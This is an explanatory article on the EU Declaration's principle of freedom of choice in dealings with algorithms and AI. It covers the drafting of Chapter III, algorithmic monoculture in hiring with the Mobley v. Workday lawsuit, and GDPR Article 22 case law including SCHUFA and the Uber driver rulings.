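# Freedom of choice in interactions with algorithms and AI: the European principle and what it requires in practice

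## What the European Declaration says about choice and AI

Freedom of choice in interactions with algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) is a principle of European Union (EU) digital policy. It holds that people should still be able to make their own informed choices when they deal with an algorithmic system, which is software that ranks, scores, recommends or decides, either by fixed rules or through a model trained on data. People meet such systems when they apply for a loan or a job, or open a video app. The principle's main statement is the *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* (2023), a political text that the three main EU institutions signed on 15 December 2022.

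Roberta Metsola signed the declaration for the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the Czech prime minister, Petr Fiala, for the Council of the European Union, where the national governments sit. The chronology on the Council's *European declaration on digital rights and principles* page begins with a Commission policy paper of March 2021. The Commission proposed a draft in January 2022, negotiations ended that November, and the Council adopted the text on 5 December. It appeared in the Official Journal on 23 January 2023, in the series for notices and information, not the one for legislation.

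The Declaration opens with twelve recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its background and purpose. Six chapters follow: people at the centre of the digital transformation, solidarity and inclusion, freedom of choice, participation in the digital public space, safety and security, and sustainability. Each chapter sets out principles in numbered points and the signatories' commitments in lettered points under the words "We commit to".

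### Chapter III, clause by clause

Chapter III, "Freedom of choice", has two parts. The first, made up of points 8 and 9 and commitments (a) to (f), covers algorithms and AI systems. The second covers people's choice of online services and businesses' ability to compete fairly to offer them.

The European Declaration states in point 8 that AI should be a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". This is the idea of human-centred AI ("human-centric" in EU texts). The point does not mention choice and, read literally, would allow a system that made excellent decisions for people without ever asking them.

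Point 9 introduces choice, stating that everyone should be empowered to benefit from algorithmic and AI systems, "including by making their own, informed choices", with protection against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Other chapters state that everyone "has the right" to education, fair working conditions, freedom of expression and privacy, but Chapter III never uses that wording. "Should be empowered" sets an aim for governments but does not give individuals a right they can claim.

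The commitments vary a good deal in strength:

- In (a) the signatories undertake to promote human-centric, trustworthy and ethical AI, from development through to use.
- In (b) they promise an "adequate level" of transparency about algorithms and AI. People should also know when they are interacting with such a system.
- Commitment (c) joins two matters: adequate datasets, to avoid discrimination, and human supervision of all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. The verb for supervision is "enable". A system must leave room for a human supervisor, but nobody promises that one will look at a given case.
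- Commitment (d) is the one about choice.
- In (e) they promise safeguards and appropriate action, including trustworthy standards, so that AI and digital systems are safe at all times.
- Commitment (f) concerns ethical standards in AI research.

The signatories commit in (d) to ensuring that technologies such as AI are "not used to pre-empt people's choices". Pre-empting a choice means settling a matter before the person concerned can decide it. "Ensuring" is stronger than "promoting", the word used in (a). The clause doesn't name a particular user of the technology, so it covers a ministry or a hospital as much as a social network. It lists health, education, employment and private life as examples, so the wording doesn't exclude other fields such as credit, housing and policing.

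The meaning of "pre-empting" is less clear. *A Digital Magna Carta?*, a comment by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the draft version of the clause as a measure against manipulation, but this is only one of several possible readings.

None of the six commitments gives a person a way to opt out of an algorithmic system, turn to a human, or appeal. Official summaries have made this unclear. The European Parliament's press release on the signing, *EU institutions endorse declaration on digital rights and principles*, lists among the agreed commitments a "freedom to choose whether to use and interact with AI systems", but Chapter III contains no such opt-out. A patient whose hospital uses AI to decide which scans a doctor sees first can cite the language on transparency and supervision, but no stated freedom to refuse the software.

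A few clauses outside Chapter III also bear on choice, and under recital 7 the chapters should not be read in isolation. In Chapter II the signatories commit to guaranteeing human oversight in important decisions that affect workers, and to offering a digital identity whose use is voluntary. In Chapter IV they commit to empowering people to make "freely given, specific choices" and to limiting the exploitation of vulnerabilities and biases, above all through targeted advertising. On paper, workers therefore get somewhat stronger protection than, for example, welfare claimants, for whom the signatories promise only to enable human oversight.

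Recital 7 also lists themes that should guide policy makers, including "restating the importance of freedom of choice in interactions with algorithms" and AI systems. Some paraphrases wrongly turn this into a promise to reduce the importance of algorithms that constrain choice. The recital contains no commitment to use fewer algorithms or give them less weight, and in point 9 the institutions want everyone to benefit from them. The word "restating" also presents the importance of freedom of choice as something that already holds.

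### From the consultation to the final wording

The European Commission consulted the public between May and September 2021, before it drafted the Declaration. Its *Report on the stakeholder consultation and engagement activities* (2022) records 609 replies, 401 of them from individual citizens. Respondents rated two principles under the heading "human-centric algorithms". The first was that algorithmic systems should not limit or purposefully misguide anyone against their autonomy and free will. Of those who answered, 77% called it very important and another 15% important. The second was that everyone should benefit from algorithmic systems that foster individual and societal well-being. Only 48% called it very important, and some respondents complained that it was unclear.

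People who answer an EU consultation on digital principles are not a cross-section of Europe, so the percentages are weak evidence of public opinion. But the same people rated both principles, so the two ratings can be compared, and respondents clearly preferred the principle about autonomy. In the final text, well-being has its own point (point 8), but the phrase "autonomy and free will" does not appear. Commitment (d) is the closest equivalent.

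Several respondents also wanted a principle that people should not depend too heavily on certain technologies, particularly those of large corporations, to determine their future or actions. Many said that public services should remain available by non-digital means, and several did not want telemedicine to replace in-person consultations. In one of the Commission's two workshops with civil society, the 16 participants voted to include offline access to services in their short list of the most important principles.

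The European Commission's draft *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* of 26 January 2022 included none of the wishes for offline access. The draft had four commitments on AI, and the final text has six. The final text added the general promise to promote human-centric AI, the commitment on research ethics, and point 8. The negotiators also reworded most of what was already in the draft.

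| Matter | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and the benefits of AI | People benefit "by making" informed choices | People benefit "including by making" informed choices |
| Transparency | "ensuring transparency" | "an adequate level of transparency" |
| Discrimination | Datasets should avoid "unlawful discrimination" | Datasets should avoid "discrimination" |
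| Human supervision | "outcomes affecting people" | "all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights" |
| Choice | Technologies "such as algorithms and artificial intelligence" should not "pre-determine" choices | Technologies "such as artificial intelligence" should not "pre-empt" choices |
| Offline services | No mention | The Declaration leaves "offline policies" untouched |

The final text is weaker than the draft on transparency, and it presents informed choice as one way people benefit from AI rather than the way. It is broader on discrimination. Human supervision now covers only outcomes that affect safety or fundamental rights, but the added "all" rules out exceptions among those outcomes.

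In the central clause, to pre-determine a choice suggests fixing its result in advance, and to pre-empt one suggests acting first, so that the person never gets to choose. "Pre-empt" seems to describe an automated refusal better, and "pre-determine" a steered decision. The loss of the word "algorithms" probably matters less than it might seem, because AI is only an example in the final clause and the heading above it still mentions algorithms.

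Under a new sentence in recital 3, the Declaration is "without prejudice" to offline policies, such as access to key public services offline. A country can therefore keep its counters and paper forms, and the Declaration gives it no excuse to drop them, but the sentence does not oblige any country to keep them. The corresponding positive principle, in point 7, is that everyone should have *online* access to key public services.

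### Legal force

The Declaration does not change the law. Under recital 10, it is declaratory and "does not affect the content of legal rules or their application". The draft had almost the same wording, and at its launch Agence Europe quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, as saying that the Commission was not creating new rights or principles. A job applicant rejected by an automated system therefore cannot sue on the basis of commitment (d) alone.

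In *Digital Decade Principles* (2022), the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory assembly of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, accepted that a political declaration could be a useful guide for later policy. But it objected that the draft mixed principles with rights, which made it hard to grasp, and it preferred the plainer list the Commission had put out for consultation. The digital rights network EDRi asked in its *Declaration of Digital Principles* whether the text would become a digital pillar for the Union or just another declaration.

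So far the Declaration is a political commitment with some links to binding EU law. Under Recital 12, the EU and its member states share the commitment to promote and implement it. The Digital Decade Policy Programme, a binding EU decision that sets digital targets for 2030, obliges the member states and the Commission to take the Declaration into account when they cooperate on the programme's general objectives. The Commission still refers to it in its 2026 recommendations under that programme. The Commission also undertook to report regularly on progress and did so from 2023 to 2025, but the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) lists no separate report on the Declaration. The recitals of the EU's regulation on AI also state that its rules should take the Declaration into account, which may help a court interpret an unclear provision but does not supply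 a provision that the regulation lacks.

The European Commission itself describes the Declaration as a bridge to EU digital laws, and three of those laws do most of the work on choice:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations may use personal data. It gives individuals rights that they can enforce, among them protection against certain decisions that a machine takes without meaningful human involvement.
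- The Digital Services Act (DSA), fully applicable since February 2024, sets duties for online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The heaviest fall on the very large ones, and some of its rules concern how platforms recommend content and design their interfaces.
- The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few practices outright, including some forms of harmful manipulation, and places requirements on the companies and public bodies that develop or use high-risk systems.

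### Where "human-centred" comes from

The terms used in point 8 are older than the Declaration. The European Economic and Social Committee says it was the first European institution to call for a "human in command" approach, in which people keep the final say over machines. The more influential source is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, written by an expert group the Commission appointed. The experts made respect for human autonomy the first of their four ethical principles. They wrote that people who interact with AI must keep full and effective self-determination, and that AI should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate them. In a paper endorsing the guidelines, the Commission called AI a tool that has to serve people with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being, a description that point 8 repeats almost word for word.

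A month later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own AI principles. One of them, titled "Human-centred values and fairness", included a "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard. The 2024 revision changed this to a capacity for human agency and oversight, which is closer to the wording of the EU guidelines.

The term "human-centric AI" entered binding law in Article 1 of the AI Act. The Act's purpose is to make the internal market work better and encourage the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, with strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Monitoring of the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* (2025) presents this aim as in line with commitments (a) and (e) of Chapter III, but does not link it to commitment (d). EU lawmakers use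 the term to describe the AI they want adopted more widely. Article 1 does not mention self-determination, to which the experts of 2019 gave prominence.

Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government published in July 2021, is more specific than the Declaration about what people may do, although neither text is legally binding. It was one of the 30 initiatives that the European Commission examined while preparing the Declaration. Both texts call for AI centred on the person, but the Spanish Charter also says that people have a right to ask for human supervision and intervention, and to challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. In dealings with public authorities, it provides for alternatives in the physical world for people who cannot or do not want to use digital means. It also reserves discretionary decisions for human officials, unless a law allows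 automation with adequate safeguards.

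## How an algorithm can constrain a choice

The Declaration does not define freedom of choice. Philosophers define freedom in several ways, and the same piece of software can restrict it under one definition but not under another.

On the simplest view, a person is free to the extent that she has options. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors, with freedom depending on how many are open and where they lead. His better-known idea is negative liberty, from his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people do not interfere with what she could otherwise do. The two ideas can lead to different conclusions about a rejected job application. The employer has removed one of the applicant's options, but it is hard to call this interference, since she had no claim to the job.

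In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, so non-interference alone is too weak a standard. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference, but she is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. An online marketplace that can close a trader's account without reasons or appeal has this kind of power over the trader, even if it never uses it.

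In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. A betting app might, for example, predict that a gambler is about to quit and offer him a bonus at that moment. He can still close the app, but if he stays, it is not for reasons he has weighed himself.

### Four kinds of constraint

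An algorithm constrains a choice most plainly when it decides in the person's place, which is pre-emption in its most literal sense. Suppose a hospital's software compares two cancer treatments by expected survival and books the one that scores higher. The patient might have accepted a shorter life for milder side effects, but nobody asks her. Even if the software's choice is medically sound, the decision was hers to make.

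A system can also control access to an opportunity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from the firm pymetrics. Job applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model then either recommends them to the employer or does not. The software removes an option from the applicant rather than a decision, because whom to hire was never her decision. The Declaration's commitment on pre-empting choices lists employment among its examples, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover more than decisions that belong to the person alone, although "employment" could also refer just to a worker's own choice of occupation.

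Steering leaves every option in place but changes which one people take, through ranking, defaults or persuasion. For example, a video app may start the next film unless the viewer stops it. If freedom means only having options, the viewer has lost no freedom. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, the app manipulates him if the influence is hidden and exploits a weakness, such as tiredness late at night. An autoplay setting that he knows about and can switch off probably doesn't meet that definition.

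The remaining constraint arises when a system becomes the only route to a service. If a council replaces its housing counter with a chatbot, tenants may get faster answers, but a tenant whose case the chatbot cannot handle has nowhere else to go. Pettit's account best explains what is wrong here, because whoever runs the chatbot now has power over her that she cannot escape. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when the last bank branch in a town closes because most customers prefer the app.

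One system can constrain different people in different ways. Workday, an American software company, sells employers a feature called Fetch that brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It steers the recruiter, who can still look elsewhere. A past applicant it leaves out loses access to that opportunity and probably never finds out.

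### When many employers share one model

A person rejected by one employer can normally try another, but that helps less if the other employer uses the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's only crop.

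Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects her with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. If all ten use one system that gives the same answer every time, the first wrong rejection settles the other nine, and the probability is 0.3. In between, the ten employers might divide evenly among a few independent systems:

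| Independent systems behind the ten employers | Probability that all ten wrongly reject her | Shut out everywhere, per million such applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000006 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 2,430 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 300,000 |

An inspector who looked at a single employer would see no difference between these rows. In all of them, each employer wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and the average qualified applicant is wrongly rejected by three of the ten employers. When employers share a system, more of the errors fall on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this "outcome homogenization" by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example, the ratio is 1 for ten independent systems and about 50,800 for one shared system.

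In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary exclusion becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, exclude a person in many settings. In their view, arbitrariness is not normally a moral problem, because one employer's odd criterion does limited harm if other employers have different ones.

The systems therefore need not be identical to fail the same people. In the 2022 experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed the same individuals more often, across three datasets. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training a small extra layer on top of an unchanged model gave more similar outcomes than retraining the model itself. So two employers who start from the same model may or may not reject the same people.

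Buying from different vendors does not reliably solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models, partly on a résumé-screening task. The larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, each makes fewer errors, but when one misjudges an applicant, another is more likely to do the same. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links such correlated biases to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

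The best evidence from real hiring comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the firm pymetrics' records for 2018 to 2022, with about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten. Both shares are higher than independent decisions would produce. This is partly because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and a few employers shared the same model.

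The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, as if each person had applied everywhere. Every applicant passed at least 52. But people who applied to a more realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models were independent.

This case lies between the extremes in the table. It is harder to say how much of the clustering comes from shared mistakes, because competent judges also agree with each other, and the study did not measure whether the games predict performance at work. The study compared its results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections fell almost exactly as they would if each firm decided independently. But the applicants in that experiment were designed to be equally attractive, which gave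 employers less reason to agree about them. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of the shared vendor.

Competition may not restore variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next candidate on the same ranking, which contains the same errors. Its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

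Raghavan has since co-written the main defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms choose. With 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm moves to the top of the list at the next. More people get jobs under independent systems only if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, which amounts to assuming more jobs. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many interacting ones.

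This limits what the worked example proves. The 0.3 is the risk that every employer's screen rejects a qualified applicant, and it does not measure the unemployment rate. The example fits loans better than jobs, because a bank can lend to everyone who passes its threshold.

For freedom of choice, though, the number of offers a person gets matters as well as whether she gets a job. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which every firm makes an offer to each candidate above a common cut-off. If the firms share an algorithm, a candidate gets offers from all of them or from none. The same number of people find work as when the firms don't share one, but only those who score above the cut-off can choose their employer.

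Hedden and Raghavan also consider the worry that a shared algorithm leaves people unable to improve their prospects by their own effort. They reply that this is true only of a caricatured system that permanently scores people on traits they cannot change. Pymetrics came fairly close to such a system, because its scores stood for 330 days at a time.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court for Northern California, depends partly on how uniform one vendor's software is. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate and that companies using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

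In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Mobley had only a "low bar" to meet at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The court found that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had objected that the tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to the next, but the court did not accept this as a reason to refuse, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains.

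Judge Rita Lin let more claims against Workday proceed in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday can face liability under California law even when both the applicant and the job are in other states. It must also answer the claim that its software flags signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

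On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Much of its argument amounts to denying that any monoculture exists. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer decides whether to switch them on, and employers make the hiring decisions. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the AI features cannot explain many of those rejections.

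The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. Even a victory for the plaintiffs would protect choice only indirectly, because they are suing over discrimination. If a shared model rejects someone everywhere for a reason unrelated to race, sex, age or disability, that person would need a different kind of claim.

### Three readings of the commitment

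The promise that AI will not pre-empt people's choices could mean at least three things.

The clause may simply restate existing law, in which case the EU keeps its promise by enforcing the laws it already has. The recitals support this reading by stating that the Declaration "recalls the most relevant rights", builds on existing EU law and changes none of it. But they also refer to "shared political intentions and commitments", and a commitment to do what the law already requires would add very little. The clause also can't be restating a general ban on pre-empting choices, because EU law doesn't contain one.

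A more demanding reading is that people must have control over the systems they deal with and remedies when something goes wrong. The clauses on informed choice, transparency and human supervision support this reading, as does point 10, under which everyone should be able to "effectively and freely" choose their online services. Recital 9 mentions "effective remedies", though in a general sentence about the digital society and economy. This reading fits the spirit of Chapter III well, but the chapter names no remedies, so the reading has to add them.

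The commitment may also require less use of systems that constrain choice. The grammar of the clause favours this reading because it limits what technology "such as artificial intelligence" may do, whether or not anyone complains or asks for an alternative. The Chapter IV commitment on vulnerabilities and biases has the same form. But the Declaration never asks for fewer algorithms in general, so it can be read to require only fewer uses that pre-empt a choice.

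Algorithms also widen choice, and any of these readings must account for that. Nobody can look through millions of videos, so viewers need some kind of filter to use the catalogue. Cheap screening lets an employer open a vacancy to anyone. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, more than recruiters could feasibly read, and without software some employers might go back to hiring from a few universities. Applicants can also benefit when employers share a system. An applicant could play most of the pymetrics games once and use the results for several jobs, although those stored results also contributed to repeated rejections.

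The restatement reading survives this objection easily, because it takes no view on how much automation there should be.

The control reading works fairly well, since a person who likes a filter can keep it. Cost is more of a problem, because a provider that has to offer human staff and reviews may raise its prices or withdraw a cheap service. Individual remedies also would not reveal monoculture, because a person can usually challenge only one decision at a time, and each of an applicant's ten rejections may look normal by itself. Bommasani and colleagues could see the pattern because they had records from 156 employers, and they recommend that policymakers open more such data to independent researchers.

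The objection is strongest against the broad form of the reduction reading, because a general cut in algorithms would remove useful filters along with harmful ones. The narrower form holds up better because systems differ in whose choice they widen. A search engine widens the choice of the person searching, while a hiring screen mainly widens the employer's. If the same screen rejects an applicant everywhere, she gains little from 2,000 other people being able to apply. She would probably be better off if fewer employers used it, although by Hedden and Raghavan's argument, someone else might then miss out on the job she gets.

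## The right to refuse a fully automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR is the binding EU rule closest to the Declaration's promise against pre-empting people's choices. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained an earlier version of Article 22.

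The right to refuse a fully automated decision has three exceptions. Under two of them, a person may have to accept the decision first and challenge it afterwards.

### How the test works

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, no human took a meaningful part in it, and its effect is serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the word broadly. Closing an account, refusing a benefit and dropping a job applicant from a shortlist all count. The Court held in the SCHUFA case, discussed below, that even a number can be a decision.

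"Solely" is harder to apply, because most organisations can point to an employee somewhere in the process. The EU's national data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidelines, which their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), later endorsed. In their view, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever score the software produces, the decision is still solely automated.

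A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a welfare benefit or a company cancels a contract. The GDPR's recitals give two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. The 2018 guidelines add access to health services and university admission. According to the guidelines, most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but regularly targeting someone in financial difficulty with adverts for high-interest loans could exceed it.

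If all three conditions hold, the organisation needs one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary". Under the guidelines' narrow reading, an organisation cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. But under the same guidelines, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to make the initial selection. It is unclear whether the average of 2,404 applications per position in the pymetrics data would be enough, because the guidelines give no number.

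Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must supply the safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, are allowed only with safeguards and either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

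### A prohibition or a right to object?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right that people must invoke. If it is a prohibition, an organisation needs an exception before it lets software decide, and a decision without one is unlawful even if nobody complains. Otherwise, the organisation can automate freely until someone objects. Many people never learn that software rejected them, so a right they had to invoke would protect very few of them.

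The wording favours the weaker reading. Article 22 says that people "have the right", and it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. When the drafters wanted a ban, as with sensitive data in Article 9, they wrote that processing "shall be prohibited". Luca Tosoni relied partly on this wording when he concluded in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) that people have to exercise the right.

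The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a prohibition. An organisation would have little reason to collect explicit consent if it could already go ahead whenever the person did not object. The 2018 guidelines adopted this reading, and in 2023 the Court of Justice described the article as a prohibition in principle that the individual does not need to invoke. That statement is part of the Court's reasoning rather than an answer to the question the German court had asked, but national courts are unlikely to ignore it.

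### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court made that remark in its first judgment on Article 22, delivered on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. It calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the results to banks and other businesses. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it decided nothing, since its customers chose whether to lend.

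The bank took the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had taken no decision. If the Court had agreed with SCHUFA, the woman could not have got a proper account of the decision from either of them.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to determine whether German law authorised the scoring and so brought it under the second exception.

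The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, but for one that refuses 60, the answer depends on how much the score contributed to those refusals. The agency's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score, so SCHUFA may sell an identical score to two banks and be taking a decision in one case but not in the other.

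The SCHUFA ruling also matters when many employers or lenders use the same model, because it places duties on the model's supplier. A hiring vendor whose "not recommended" rating usually leads to rejection looks similar to a credit agency. But SCHUFA, the credit agency in the case, produces scores for its own purposes, so the GDPR treats it as a controller, an organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Many software vendors claim only to process data on each employer's instructions. If that is true, the Article 22 duties stay with the employer.

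### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers were in Britain and Portugal but sued in the Netherlands, where both companies had the entities responsible for the drivers' data.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said the decisions were not solely automated because members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court wanted proof that the review was real. Uber had not shown, for example, what qualifications the reviewers had, and the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic. The appeal ruling is important because it in effect puts the burden of proof on the company, which is the only party that knows what its reviewers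 do.

Across the three rulings, the court also applied Article 22 to the systems that assigned rides, calculated fares, rated drivers and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court found their effect on drivers' earnings significant enough, even though none of them ends a driver's contract. An employer that uses software only to assign shifts could therefore come under Article 22.

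After the drivers won, Uber did not properly comply with the order to explain its automated decisions, so in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

EU lawmakers have since gone further for this group of workers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, even if the worker consents to automation or the company claims it is necessary. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

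### One loan application

Suppose Marta applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software obtains her score from a credit agency, compares it with a cut-off and refuses her within seconds. This is a decision, and the GDPR's recitals list this kind of refusal as an example of a significant effect. Whether Article 22 applies, and to whom, depends on what the bank's staff do.

| What happens at the bank | Does Article 22 apply? |
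|---|---|
| Software refuses her and nobody opens the file | Yes, to the bank, and to the agency if its score largely determined the refusal |
| A clerk sees only the score and confirms every refusal | Almost certainly yes, because the clerk adds nothing |
| A loan officer reads the file and may overrule the score, but hardly ever lends to a low scorer | Perhaps not to the bank, but probably to the agency |
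| A loan officer treats the score as one factor and often lends to low scorers | Probably to neither |

In the first two rows, the bank needs an exception. It could argue that an instant answer is necessary for an online loan contract. On the strict reading, this argument probably fails, because banks assessed loans by hand for decades and could do so again, though more slowly. Unless a national law authorises the automation, the bank then has to ask for Marta's explicit consent.

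A loan applicant's consent counts under the GDPR only if she gives it freely, so she must be able to say no without losing the chance of a loan. In practice, the bank would have to let her apply another way, for example through an employee. The strict reading of "necessary" therefore gives people a human alternative that Article 22 does not mention. A bank that can rely on the contract exception has no such obligation and can refuse her automatically, offering human review only if she objects.

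If the bank has no valid exception, its decision is unlawful. Marta can complain to the data protection authority, which can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She can also go to court and claim compensation for any damage. But she has no right to the loan, and a human reviewer may refuse her for the same reasons.

Marta has some protection even if Article 22 does not apply. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. That also covers the last two rows of the table, so the dispute over "solely" now matters less for ordinary consumer loans. It remains important for jobs, housing and most other decisions.

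### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its proposed changes to the GDPR include two that concern Article 22.

The first change rephrased the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a permission, stating that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only under one of the three exceptions. The second widened the contract exception, so that a decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Marta's bank could then rely on this exception even though its staff were able to assess her application.

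Accounts of how national governments in the Council handled this proposal seem to conflict. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 among those that "appear to have been removed". In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* stated more firmly that the proposal to weaken the article was "no longer present". But in June, Barczentewicz (2026) wrote in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council had kept the broader rewrite and restored only the "right not to be subject" wording. He was comparing the Council's text with comments submitted in March by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported much of the Commission's package.

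The two accounts describe different drafts. EDRi assessed the first, apparently the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, while Barczentewicz discussed the third, of 21 May. In the third draft, the Council of the EU (2026) does replace the text of Article 22, merging the rule and its exceptions into one paragraph and renumbering the rest. But it restores the right, with the familiar safeguards of human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a chance to contest the decision.

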